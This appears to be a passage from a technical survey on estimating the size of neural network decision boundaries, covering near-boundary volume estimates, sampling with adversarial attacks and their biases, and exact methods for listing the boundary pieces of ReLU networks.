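The attack makes this possible in high dimensions because it searches for a differently labelled point directly, without needing many random samples nearby. Cuevas, Fraiman and Rodríguez-Casal (2007), in *A nonparametric approach to the estimation of lengths and surface areas*, used random samples to measure outlines in images from labels alone. They scattered points over a picture and counted a location as near the outline if points from both inside and outside the shape lay within ε of it. Their bound on the error shrinks like N^(−1/(2n)) for N points in n dimensions. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many points in a plane, but 2⁶¹⁴⁴ times as many for CIFAR-10 images.

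### From volume to surface area

Burfitt and colleagues want to know how large the boundary itself is, as a measure of how complicated the classifier is. A thin layer around a surface has a volume of about its thickness times the surface's area. The near-boundary set extends ε to each side, so in l2

volume ≈ 2ε × surface area of the boundary

In a space of 3,072 dimensions, "surface area" means the 3,071-dimensional equivalent.

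*Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (Lezeau and Lotz, 2026) traces such formulas back to Jakob Steiner, who showed in 1840 that the volume of a convex body enlarged by ε is a cubic polynomial in ε. Hermann Weyl generalized this to smooth surfaces in 1939. When ε is small enough, his tube formula gives the exact volume of the layer as a polynomial whose first term is 2ε times the surface's area. The later terms depend on curvature, and the next one is proportional to ε³. There is no ε² term because a bend enlarges the layer on one side and shrinks it on the other, and the two effects cancel to that order. For a circle of radius R they cancel completely, so the layer's area is π(R + ε)² − π(R − ε)² = 4πRε, exactly 2ε times the circumference.

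Other norms weight the area by direction, as Chambolle, Lisini and Lussardi (2012) prove in a general form in *A Remark on the Anisotropic Outer Minkowski content*. For l∞, the weight of a flat piece is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is largest for diagonal pieces. Burfitt and colleagues use an l∞ attack, so they measure the weighted area. If a change in training turned the boundary towards diagonal directions, their measurement would rise even if the true area stayed the same.

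Theory alone gives no usable estimate of the near-boundary set's size for realistic networks. Lezeau and Lotz prove an upper bound on the share of a ball that lies within ε of a smooth network's boundary, and for small ε the bound is proportional to ε. But for a network with h sigmoid units (a smooth alternative to ReLU units), the general bound contains the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2). This factor is 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ for 100 units, so the bound exceeds 100% at any practical value of ε. The bound also doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

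### When the first-order formula fails

How small ε must be depends on the boundary's curvature, and in high dimensions it may have to be very small. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius R and ε is R/1000. The formula is almost exact in three dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions the true volume is 3.5 times the formula's value, because the sphere curves the same way in 3,071 directions and the effects accumulate.

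Real boundaries are much less extreme than the sphere. Paiton and colleagues measured boundary curvature in CIFAR-10 networks with smooth units and found that, at every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. The ε³ term depends on products of pairs of curvatures, so opposite signs partly cancel. They also found less curvature on the boundary between pairs of test images than near adversarial examples, and less still after adversarial training. These results suggest that the sphere is a poor model of real boundaries, but they don't give a safe value of ε.

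A ReLU network's boundary is flat except where its pieces join. The toy classifier with score max(0, a) + max(0, b) − 1 shows the effect of corners. In the square where a and b run from −1 to 2, its boundary has length 2 + √2, or 3.414. At ε = 0.1 the formula gives an area of 0.6828, slightly above the exact figure of 0.6824, because the two strips overlap on the inside of each corner by slightly more than the small wedge the layer gains on the outside. These corrections are tiny, but they may add up in a deep network, which can have an enormous number of joins.

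With three or more labels, the surface between "cat" and "dog" can also end where it meets the region labelled "fox". Lezeau and Lotz point out that the neighbourhood of a surface with an edge includes extra volume around that edge, just as the neighbourhood of a line segment has a rounded cap at each end. Burfitt and colleagues expect this extra volume to be negligible when ε is small.

Layers around separate parts of the boundary can also overlap. The earlier classifier on the line from 0 to 10, with boundaries at 5.2, 7 and 9, has a near-boundary set of length 3 at ε = 0.5, which matches the formula. At ε = 1 the formula gives 6, but the layers around 5.2 and 7 both cover the stretch from 6 to 6.2, so the true length is 5.8.

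For a real network, the layers around the decision boundary can quickly cover nearly all the data as they widen. The table shows how many of 100 test images had a boundary point within various l2 distances. The counts are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for two CIFAR-10 networks, both of which classified all 100 images correctly.

| l2 radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
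|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 |

The count is roughly proportional to the radius up to 1 for the adversarially trained network, but for the ordinary network it is no longer proportional by 0.25, since 2.5 times 46 is more than 100.

### Where to draw the points

Burfitt and colleagues propose three domains:

- The whole input cube contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1.
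- Boxes around training images contain every image whose pixels all differ from a training image's by at most δ.
- Boxes around boundary points have the same shape but different centres. To find a centre, they take two training images with different labels and look at the label halfway between them, which reveals a half of the segment that must contain a label change. They repeat this ten times on the remaining half.

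The whole cube is the least useful place to sample, although it is the obvious choice. A random point in it looks like television static, so the measurement mostly describes parts of the boundary unrelated to the task. The attack also works badly there because it follows the gradient of the training loss, and in networks trained for a long time this gradient often rounds to zero far from the data. The paper omits the whole-cube results because of noise.

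If we draw a point uniformly from a box of half-width δ, its l2 distance from a given plane has a standard deviation of only δ/√3. For δ = 0.05 that is 0.029, although a typical point in a CIFAR-10 box is 1.6 from the centre. This effect also makes random noise a poor test of robustness. As a result, about 55% of such a box lies within an l∞ distance of 0.0005 of a flat, randomly oriented piece of boundary through its centre, but almost none of it lies that close to a piece that passes well away from the centre.

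The boxes around training images mainly show how many of those images lie very close to the boundary. The boxes around boundary points always contain some boundary near the middle, but differ in how that boundary is oriented and how much more of it folds through the box.

For MNIST, Burfitt and colleagues found that the near-boundary share of the boxes around training images grew faster than in proportion to ε. They attribute this to curvature, but a flat boundary can also produce it. Suppose a flat, randomly oriented piece of the boundary lies 0.35 from the centre of an MNIST box with δ = 0.2, which is three standard deviations. Doubling ε from 0.0015 to 0.003 raises the share from 0.29% to 0.76%, a factor of 2.7, because the layer reaches further towards the centre, where more of the box's volume lies. An MNIST box has 1,568 walls whose small effects add up, although Burfitt and colleagues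 argue that the walls of a box hardly matter because the boundary meets each one at nearly a right angle.

### What the measurements found

Burfitt and colleagues measured fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each measurement they drew 10⁵ points and used the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With two labels and no unit switching on or off, no other l∞ change of that size raises the loss more. With more labels, or when units switch, the step can fail to cross a boundary that lies within l∞ distance ε of the point.

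They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting. The dropout rate is the probability that training temporarily removes a given unit of the last hidden layer. For the convolutional networks, the near-boundary share around training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy.

| Data set and training algorithm | Dropout rate with best accuracy | Dropout rate with smallest share around training images |
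|---|---|---|
| MNIST, stochastic gradient descent | Highest tested | Highest tested |
| MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Around the boundary points between classes, the share generally rose with dropout. The more accurate networks therefore tended to have less boundary near the training images and more between the classes. Burfitt and colleagues summarise their results by saying that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy. That is too strong, because only the share near the training images tended to fall as accuracy rose. They also trained the convolutional networks for 10 to 50 more passes through the data for each 0.1 increase in dropout rate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of dropout from those of training time.

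The fully connected networks followed no single pattern. On MNIST, accuracy peaked near the minimum of the share around training images. On Fashion-MNIST, it peaked near a maximum of the share between classes. On CIFAR-10, where the data were noisy, three small peaks in accuracy matched three minima of the share between classes. These matches are weak evidence, because some match is likely by chance when there are two curves to choose from and either a maximum or a minimum counts.

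All these measurements use radii between 0.0003 and 0.003. The usual CIFAR-10 radius in security tests, 8/255, is about ten times the largest of these and a hundred times the smallest. Even the largest is less than one step of brightness (1/255, or 0.0039), so no two different images stored in 8-bit format are that close together. Burfitt and colleagues chose small radii to keep the volume proportional to ε and the one-step attack reliable. Small radii suit a study of the boundary's shape, but the resulting shares can't be used to estimate how many photographs an attacker could get misclassified at 8/255.

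### Sampling error and attack failure

The estimate can be wrong because the sample happened to be unrepresentative, or because the attack missed label changes that exist.

Sampling error is easy to control. If N independent points estimate a share, the probability of an error of ξ or more is at most

2e^(−2Nξ²)

For N = 10⁵ and ξ = 0.01, the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁹. Burfitt and colleagues give 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ because they omit the leading 2, which covers errors in both directions. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so 10⁵ points work as well for photographs as for inputs with two coordinates.

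An error of one percentage point is large if the true share is 0.1%. For small shares, the number of hits (sampled points that fall in the set) matters more than the total number of points, and it takes about 100 hits to get a typical error of 10% of the share. A smaller ε produces fewer hits from the same sample, so ε can't be arbitrarily small.

The bound also applies only to the domain sampled. Burfitt and colleagues spread their 10⁵ points over boxes around 10⁴ centres, about ten to a box. Points in the same box often give the same result, so for a claim about all training images the effective sample size could be closer to 10⁴. At that size, the bound on the probability of an error above one percentage point rises from four in a billion to 27%.

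Failed attacks always bias the estimate downwards, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this bias. Suppose 10% of the domain is in the near-boundary set and the attack finds a label change for 80% of those points. The estimate then approaches 8% as the sample grows. With a million points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.95% to 8.05%, which excludes the true value of 10%.

The size of the bias depends on the attack. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of strong attacks with distances from MIPVerify, a complete verifier. The attacks' distances were on average 4.09% longer on MNIST and 2.21% longer on CIFAR-10. If every distance were 4% too long, and the share were proportional to ε, the estimated share would be about 4% too low, for example 6% instead of 6.25%. That error would be tolerable, but a few distances could be far too long even when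 the average error is small, and the comparison doesn't cover a one-step attack used alone.

A better fix is to run a certificate on every point that the attack fails to flip. Suppose that, of 10,000 sampled points, the attack flips 620 within ε, certificates prove that 8,900 are outside the set, and 480 remain undecided. The near-boundary set then contains between 6.2% (620/10,000) and 11% ((620 + 480)/10,000) of the sample. Allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence widens the range to about 5.7% to 11.6% of the domain.

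Sampling more points would remove most of that widening but leave the gap between 6.2% and 11%. Running a complete verifier on a random selection of the undecided points can narrow the gap. If it settled 100 of the 480 and found 40 inside the set, the best estimate would be 192 inside among all 480, and 812/10,000, or 8.1%, for the whole sample. This works only if the verifier finishes on every selected point, since those it fails to settle may differ from the rest. At radii as small as those of Burfitt and colleagues, few units can switch within ε, so the verifier should finish on nearly all points. At 8/255 on a large network, most points might stay undecided.

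### When no sampled point is near the boundary

Suppose all 100,000 points go through an exact test and none is in the near-boundary set. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. So the share is below about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. A system receiving a million inputs a day from the same distribution could still get up to 30 near-boundary inputs a day on average.

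If the points were tested only with an attack, the bound applies to the share of points that this attack can flip. If the attack finds half of all near-boundary points, the bound on the near-boundary share doubles to 6 × 10⁻⁵, and if its success rate is unknown, there is no bound on that share. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing such trials, gives the same 3/n rule and recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were.

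The limit doesn't apply to another domain either. Boxes of half-width 0.2 around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fill less than 10⁻¹²¹⁷ of the input cube. Even if every point in those boxes were within ε of the boundary, a uniform sample of the cube would almost certainly include none of them.

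## Listing every boundary piece of a small network

Sampling can miss parts of the boundary. If the classifier is small enough, we can instead list every flat piece of the boundary. We can then use the list to compute the exact distance from any input to the boundary, under any norm.

### Models with simple boundaries

A linear classifier with two labels has a single score w·x + b, so its boundary is one hyperplane. By the distance formula given earlier, its near-boundary set is the slab of inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ ε‖w‖\*. With more labels, each pair can add one boundary piece, which contains the inputs where their two scores tie and no other score is higher. Ten labels make 45 pairs, so the boundary has at most 45 pieces.

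A decision tree assigns a label by testing one coordinate at a time, for example whether a is at most 0.5. Inputs with the same test results form a box, and the boundary consists of the faces where boxes with different labels touch.

For example, let a and b run from 0 to 1. Suppose the tree outputs 1 if a is above 0.5 and b is above 0.3, and outputs 0 otherwise. One face of the boundary is a = 0.5 with b from 0.3 to 1, and the other is b = 0.3 with a from 0.5 to 1. The rest of the line a = 0.5 is not part of the boundary, because the tree outputs 0 on both sides of it.

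For a larger tree, a program can check every pair of differently labelled boxes for a shared face. A tree with 1,000 boxes has fewer than 500,000 pairs. The program can also easily compute the distance from an input to a face by moving each coordinate to the nearest value the face allows and measuring the change in the chosen norm. A forest of trees that vote is harder to handle because each of its boxes is the overlap of one box from every tree, so the number of boxes can multiply with each added tree.

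A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. If it measures closeness in l2, the inputs equally far from two training points p and q lie on the hyperplane

2(q − p)·x = ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

Parts of these hyperplanes form the walls between the training points' Voronoi cells, and the decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. Two cells share at most one wall, so the boundary can't have more pieces than there are pairs of training points with different labels, whatever the input dimension. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.1 billion such pairs.

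Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing an affine function under affine constraints, can test whether p and q share a wall. It checks whether some point on the hyperplane is closer to p and q than to every other training point.

### Crossing from region to region

A ReLU network takes more work, because its score has a different formula in each activation region. We can't try every on-off pattern of the units, since 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, but most of these patterns can't occur for any input. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two units depend on the same sum x + y. One switches on when the sum reaches −1 and the other when it reaches 0, so no input can switch on the second unit alone, and the network has three regions instead of four.

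A search can avoid the impossible patterns by starting in a real region and moving only to its neighbours. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, describe a search of this kind for analysing neural networks that control machines. With a small change, it lists boundary pieces:

1. Run the network on any input and record which units are on.
2. Keep those units fixed and write each unit's z as an affine function of the input. The region is the set of inputs where z ≥ 0 for every unit that is on and z ≤ 0 for every unit that is off. The score is now a single affine function too.
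3. Use linear programming to find the lowest and highest score in the region. If the lowest is negative and the highest is positive, the inputs in the region with score zero form a boundary piece.
4. Find the region's facets, which are its flat walls. Many of the inequalities in step 2 are redundant because the others imply them. To test an inequality, remove it and see whether the others allow any input to violate it. If they do, it forms a facet.
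5. Cross each facet by switching every unit whose z is zero all along it.
6. Go back to step 2 for each new on-off pattern, and stop when there are none left.

For each region, the original version of step 3 finds the inputs that the network maps to a chosen set of outputs. If the only output in that set is a score of 0, these inputs form the region's boundary piece.

The search reaches every region of a convex domain because a chain of facet crossings connects any two regions. A straight segment from a point inside one region to a point inside the other gives such a chain. If the segment passes through a corner or edge where facets meet, a tiny shift makes it cross between regions only through facets.

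The toy classifier with score max(0, a) + max(0, b) − 1 is small enough to search by hand on the square where a and b run from −1 to 2. The search starts at (−0.5, −0.5), in the region where both units are off. This region has two facets inside the square, a = 0 and b = 0. Crossing a = 0 turns on the first unit, and crossing b = 0 turns on the second. From either of these new regions, crossing the other line leads to the region where both units are on. Crossing either of that region's facets inside the square leads back to a region already visited, so the search stops.

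| Units on | Region | Score | Lowest and highest score | Boundary piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | a and b from −1 to 0 | −1 | −1 and −1 | None |
| First | a from 0 to 2, b from −1 to 0 | a − 1 | −1 and 1 | a = 1, with b from −1 to 0 |
| Second | a from −1 to 0, b from 0 to 2 | b − 1 | −1 and 1 | b = 1, with a from −1 to 0 |
| Both | a and b from 0 to 2 | a + b − 1 | −1 and 3 | a + b = 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |

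With more than two labels, step 3 goes through each pair of labels and requires their scores to tie and no other label's score to be higher.

Step 4 can take most of the time. A network with 300 units and 40,000 regions needs up to 12 million linear programs, one for each unit in each region. Most of these only confirm that an inequality is redundant. Gaines and Bi prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) that, for almost all choices of weights, the regions of a fully connected network have on average at most 2n facets, where n is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. With five inputs, regions therefore average at most ten facets, although step 2 produces 300 inequalities for each region. Vincent and Schwager found that a quick preliminary test, which encloses the region in a box, could identify up to 90% of the redundant inequalities.

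### From the list to the near-boundary set

The near-boundary set is the union of all the pieces after each is enlarged by ε. An input is in the set if its distance to at least one piece is at most ε.

For the earlier test input (0.6, −0.1), the l2 distances to the three pieces are 0.4 (a = 1), 0.354 (a + b = 1) and 1.253 (b = 1). The smallest, 0.354, is the input's distance to the boundary. Earlier, four calls to a complete verifier narrowed this distance to between 0.349 and 0.356.

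Finding the nearest point on a piece is a linear program in l1 or l∞ and a quadratic program in l2. When the list is long, we can avoid solving many of these programs by using the formula for the distance to a hyperplane, because the distance to a piece is at least the distance to the hyperplane containing it. For example, the line b = 1 is 1.1 away from the test input, so once we have found a piece at distance 0.354, we can skip the piece on that line.

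In two dimensions we can also calculate the exact area of the near-boundary set. For the toy example at ε = 0.1, the l2 area is 0.6824, as given earlier, or 7.6% of the square's area of 9. To get it, we start with the strips' total area of 0.6828. At each of the two 45° corners, we then subtract an overlap of ε² tan 22.5° (0.0041) and add a wedge of πε²/8 (0.0039).

In l∞, enlarging a piece means placing a square of side 0.2 around each of its points. The calculation is then:

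- The piece on a = 1 becomes a rectangle 0.2 wide and 1.1 high, with an area of 0.22. It extends 0.1 past the corner at (1, 0) but stops at the edge of the domain.
- The piece on b = 1 also gives 0.22.
- The diagonal piece becomes a hexagon with an area of 0.44.
- The hexagon overlaps each rectangle in a square of area 0.04.

The total is 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80, or 8.9% of the domain. The same calculation gives exactly 8ε for any ε up to 1. The l∞ set is larger than the l2 set only because the layer around the diagonal piece is √2 times as thick.

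In more than a few dimensions, computing all the overlaps is impractical, and estimating the volume by sampling is easier. The list still helps because it gives the exact distance from each sampled point to the boundary. The estimate then has only sampling error, without the downward bias that failed attacks cause.

### Other ways to make the list

Exact methods differ in what they produce and in whether an interrupted run leaves anything useful.

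| Method | Output | If it stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Facet crossing | Inequalities and an affine score for each region | The regions found so far are correct |
| Edge subdivision | Corners of the regions and the edges between them | Later layers are missing everywhere |
| Tropical geometry | The exact number of pieces, each as a tie between two affine functions | No count |
| Two-dimensional slice | All regions and boundary lines within one plane | Later layers are missing |

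Facet crossing as described above visits every region, including those without any boundary. *Analytic Marching* (2020) deals with networks that represent three-dimensional shapes, where only the surface matters. It starts on one face of the surface and crosses that face's edges to the neighbouring faces. In the toy example, this would visit three regions instead of four, and the saving can be much larger in a real network. But it finds only the part of the boundary connected to its starting point. If a classifier labels two separate areas of the input space "positive", a search that starts on the edge of one area never reaches the edge of the other.

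**Edge subdivision.** *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) starts with a box and cuts it along each unit's switching surface in turn, layer by layer. The method stores only corners and edges. For each unit, it computes z at every corner and finds the edges where z has opposite signs at the two ends. The switching surface crosses each of these edges at a point that linear interpolation gives exactly. The method splits the edge there, then joins new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

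In the toy example, the first unit cuts the square along a = 0 and the second along b = 0, which leaves nine corners and twelve edges. We then treat the score as one more unit. The score has opposite signs at the ends of four edges, and it crosses zero on those edges at (1, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Joining these points gives the three boundary pieces.

Earlier programs subdivided whole regions instead of edges. An edge in n dimensions can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions, so those programs calculated the same crossing point many times. Berzins's program handles millions of corners and edges in seconds on an ordinary graphics card, but he considers it impractical for more than eight inputs, even with small networks. One reason is the starting box, which has about a million corners in 20 dimensions.

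If only the boundary matters, the program can discard an edge when every remaining unit, including the output, has the same sign at both ends. For a two-input network that represents the outline of a rabbit, this reduced the number of edges after the last layer from 2,576 to 228.

*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) uses tropical geometry, a kind of algebra based on maximums and sums. Any ReLU network's score can be written as F − G, where F and G are each a maximum of affine functions. For the toy score, F is max(0, a, b, a + b) and G is 1.

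The boundary is where F equals G. To find its pieces, combine all five functions into max(0, a, b, a + b, 1) and look for places where one of F's functions ties with G's for the maximum:

- a ties with 1 where b is at most 0.
- b ties with 1 where a is at most 0.
- a + b ties with 1 where neither a nor b is negative.
- 0 never ties with 1.

That gives the same three pieces. Piwek and colleagues do this for larger networks by turning each affine function into a point, with its coefficients and constant as coordinates. They then compute the upper surface of the points' convex hull. Each edge of that surface between a point from F and a point from G corresponds to one boundary piece. Earlier tropical methods found only a larger set that contains the boundary, so they gave upper bounds on the number of pieces. The new method is exact but impractical for large networks, because the sets of points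 grow quickly with the number of inputs and layers.

Piwek and colleagues used their method to study the effect of adversarial training on networks that separate two interlocking spirals in the plane. In the pair of networks they illustrate, the boundary had 491 pieces after ordinary training and 254 after adversarial training.

That pair exaggerates the typical effect. The table shows averages over ten runs for a network with two hidden layers of 30 units each.

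| Training | Boundary pieces | All affine pieces | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.60% |
| With random noise added to the inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 99.15% |
| Adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.35% |

On average, adversarial training reduced the number of boundary pieces by 31%, compared with 48% in the illustrated pair. It also reduced the total number of affine pieces by 35%, so the boundary's share of them stayed at about a fifth. Ordinary training sometimes failed to learn the spiral shape, which may have affected its boundary-piece count. On an easier task with a smaller network, adversarial training reduced the average number of boundary pieces only from 43 to 36.

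The count is also a poor measure of the size of the near-boundary set, because long and tiny pieces each count as one. Piwek and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores length.

**Two-dimensional slices.** None of these methods can list the whole boundary of a network with thousands of inputs, but an exact list within a plane may still be possible. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) starts with a polygon in a plane, such as the plane through three training images. Two coordinates specify each point in the plane, so the network behaves there like one with two inputs. The first layer's units divide the polygon along straight lines. The second layer's units divide each resulting region along further straight lines, and so on until the last layer, where the program draws the line on which the score is zero.

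The running time depends more on the number of regions in the slice than on the number of inputs. For a random one-layer network with 8,002 inputs and 1,000 units, the program took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions. For the much larger image classifier VGG16, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000. Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers in their VGG networks with simpler operations, so the results are exact for the modified networks rather than the standard ones. On two-input networks, Berzins's program was on average about 20 times faster than theirs, partly because it uses a graphics card for steps that theirs runs on the main processor. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves the efficient computation of slices in more than two dimensions to future research.

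### How large a network these methods can handle

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) describe a parallel version of facet crossing for deep networks. They use it to prove that control systems are stable, which requires checking a condition in every activation region. The first layer of a network divides the domain into large regions, and later layers only cut these into smaller ones. Different processor cores can therefore search different large regions without finding the same small region twice.

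For each new region, the code solves one linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside, then uses a convex hull algorithm to find all the facets and corners together. This replaces a separate test for each unit. Yarbrough and colleagues expect it to be faster when there are few inputs and linear programming to become the better choice as the number grows.

The output is a list of activation regions, not boundary pieces, but checking the corners of each region makes it easy to find those that contain a boundary piece. In a bounded region, an affine score has its lowest and highest values at corners. If the score is negative at one corner and positive at another, the region contains a boundary piece.

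The table compares their running times with those of the programs by Vincent and Schwager and by Gaines and Bi. Each run had a one-hour limit.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | Vincent and Schwager | Gaines and Bi | Yarbrough and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 1 | 5 × 128 | 236 | 2.7 s | 105.2 s | 4.6 s |
| Lunar lander control | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
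| Shape of a rabbit | 3 | 3 × 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 s | 71.5 s | 5.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s | 8.0 s |
| Aircraft formation control | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | 940.2 s |

Yarbrough and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 150 times. That figure matches their result against the slower of two rival programs on the collision avoidance network, which has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Against the other rival, Vincent and Schwager's program, the speed-up on the same network is about 44 times. Vincent and Schwager's program was the fastest of the three on the two networks in the table with the fewest regions. The tests ran on a 64-core processor, so the speed-up would probably be smaller on a laptop.

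The number of units is a poor guide to how long a listing takes. The aircraft formation network has 512 hidden units and about 6.4 million regions in its domain. Gaines and Bi tried to list the regions of a network that predicts house prices in California, which also has eight inputs but only 128 hidden units. They stopped after 8 million regions without finishing.

For images, Gaines and Bi analysed only the last few layers of their networks, treating the output of an earlier layer as the input. With five such inputs for an MNIST network, they could list every region. Distances in a boundary list made this way would be measured in the space of that earlier layer's outputs, so a distance of 0.1 from the boundary wouldn't tell us how far the image's pixels must change to reach it.

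A full listing may be unnecessary if only a small part of the input space matters. In *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the space only where a particular question requires it and keep upper and lower bounds on the score elsewhere.

### How a listing can go wrong

**Degenerate intersections.** Many listing methods assume that at most n switching surfaces meet at any point in n dimensions. This holds for almost all weights, but people sometimes choose weights that violate it. Yarbrough and colleagues use stability networks whose first-layer constants are zero, so all of that layer's hyperplanes pass through the origin. They report that Vincent and Schwager's program gives incorrect results on such networks.

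The score can also be degenerate. If we remove the −1 from the toy score, it becomes max(0, a) + max(0, b), which is zero throughout the region where neither a nor b is positive. Suppose the label is "positive" when the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The decision boundary then consists of two walls of that region: a = 0 with b at most 0, and b = 0 with a at most 0. Step 3 of the search finds neither, because the score is never negative. A looser test that accepts any input with score zero would report the whole region as boundary. *Learning and Meshing from Deep Implicit Surface Networks Using an Efficient Implementation* (2021) assumes that the surface where the score is zero never coincides with a region's wall. If this assumption may fail, a program should also compare the labels on the two sides of every facet.

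Rounding errors can make a linear program give the wrong answer about a very thin region. Gaines and Bi slightly relax each inequality before testing it to reduce these errors. Yarbrough and colleagues skip any region whose largest inscribed ball is smaller than a set tolerance. But a thin region can be long, so skipping it can leave a long boundary piece off the list.

One way to check a list is to find boundary points by halving segments between differently labelled inputs, as Burfitt and colleagues did. If any of these points is not on a listed piece, the list is incomplete. Passing many such checks doesn't prove that the list is complete, because small pieces are easy to miss.

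**Duplicate regions.** Suppose we add two identical units to the toy network, each with output max(0, b + 0.5), and give them weights of 1 and −1 in the score. They cancel, so the classifier is unchanged. But both switch on at b = −0.5, which increases the number of regions from four to six and cuts the piece on a = 1 in two. The list now has four pieces, although the near-boundary set is the same. Piwek and colleagues' method also counts such regions separately, so their totals can include duplicates of this kind.

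Identical units can also make the search miss regions. If the search tests each of two identical inequalities while keeping the other, both appear redundant and it never crosses that facet. If it crosses the facet but switches only one unit, it arrives at an impossible pattern. Vincent and Schwager therefore remove duplicate inequalities before testing for facets, then switch all the units that share a facet at once.

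A boundary piece just outside the domain covered by the listing can be within ε of inputs inside it. If inputs beyond the domain's edge are possible, the listing should cover the domain enlarged by ε. This is unnecessary for images when the domain's edge is the limit of valid pixel values.

An exact slice contains every boundary line in its plane, but it can make an input look much further from the boundary than it is. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is a hyperplane at l2 distance 0.25. In 3,072 dimensions, a random two-dimensional slice through the image usually runs almost parallel to the hyperplane, so the boundary line in the slice is typically about √(3072/2), or 39, times as far away, at a distance of about 10. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested, nearly all the images were within 0.25 of the boundary, but most random slices would make them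 look far from it.

A slice can miss the boundary entirely. Humayun and colleagues used fixed slices through images from the data set to follow a network as it learned to distinguish Egyptian cats from tabby cats. In one slice, the boundary moved out of view between the 100th and 150th passes through the data. Anyone who saw only that slice might think the network gave every image the same label.

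## Why a complete list is out of reach in high dimensions

The full listings described above covered networks with at most eight inputs, whereas a small photograph has thousands. At that size, the boundary can have too many pieces to write down, no fast general method exists for finding or counting them, and even if a list is complete, there may be no quick way to prove it.

### The number of pieces

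The toy classifier with score max(0, a) + max(0, b) − 1 extends naturally to n inputs:

score = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + … + max(0, xₙ) − 1

If the inputs in a group are positive and the rest are negative, the score is the sum of the group minus 1. It is therefore zero on the flat piece where the group adds up to 1. Each nonempty group gives a different piece, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 pieces. The last column below assumes a program that lists a million pieces a second.

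| Inputs | Boundary pieces | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Instant |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 784 | 10²³⁶ | 3 × 10²²² years |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so only one of the pieces, the one where all inputs are positive, lies among valid images. But if each unit switches on at 0.5 instead of 0, and the constant is −0.25 instead of −1, all 10²³⁶ pieces lie among valid images.

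The toy network's exponential count is typical of its architecture. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, studied networks with n inputs and one hidden layer of n units. They proved that, for almost all weights, the boundary of such a network has exactly 2ⁿ − 2ᵐ pieces if it exists. Here m is the number of units whose weight in the score has the same sign as the score's constant. In the toy network the constant is negative and all these weights are positive, so m is 0. A boundary requires at least one weight of the opposite sign to the constant, so m is at most n − 1 and there are at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ pieces. Training can therefore at most halve the list, unless it reaches one of the exceptional sets of weights.

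The shapes are fairly simple. Vallin and colleagues show that when the number of pieces is at its maximum, the boundary encloses a convex region. They also show that these networks can produce only n different boundaries, counting two boundaries as the same if an invertible affine map turns one into the other. With more layers, the number of pieces can grow much larger, but many of the pieces then depend on each other.

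A huge list doesn't by itself make it hard to test an input. Take an input to the toy classifier with a negative score, and measure distance in l2. For a group of k inputs, the distance to the hyperplane where they add up to 1 is

(1 − sum of the group) / √k

Among groups of k inputs, the k largest have the largest sum and so give the shortest distance. We can therefore sort the inputs, compute one distance for each k from 1 to n, and take the smallest. Distances to whole hyperplanes are enough because the region with a negative score is convex. For the earlier test input (0.6, −0.1), the distances are 0.4 for k = 1 and 0.5/√2 = 0.354 for k = 2, so the boundary distance is 0.354, as before. With 784 inputs, this method computes 784 distances instead of 10²³⁶.

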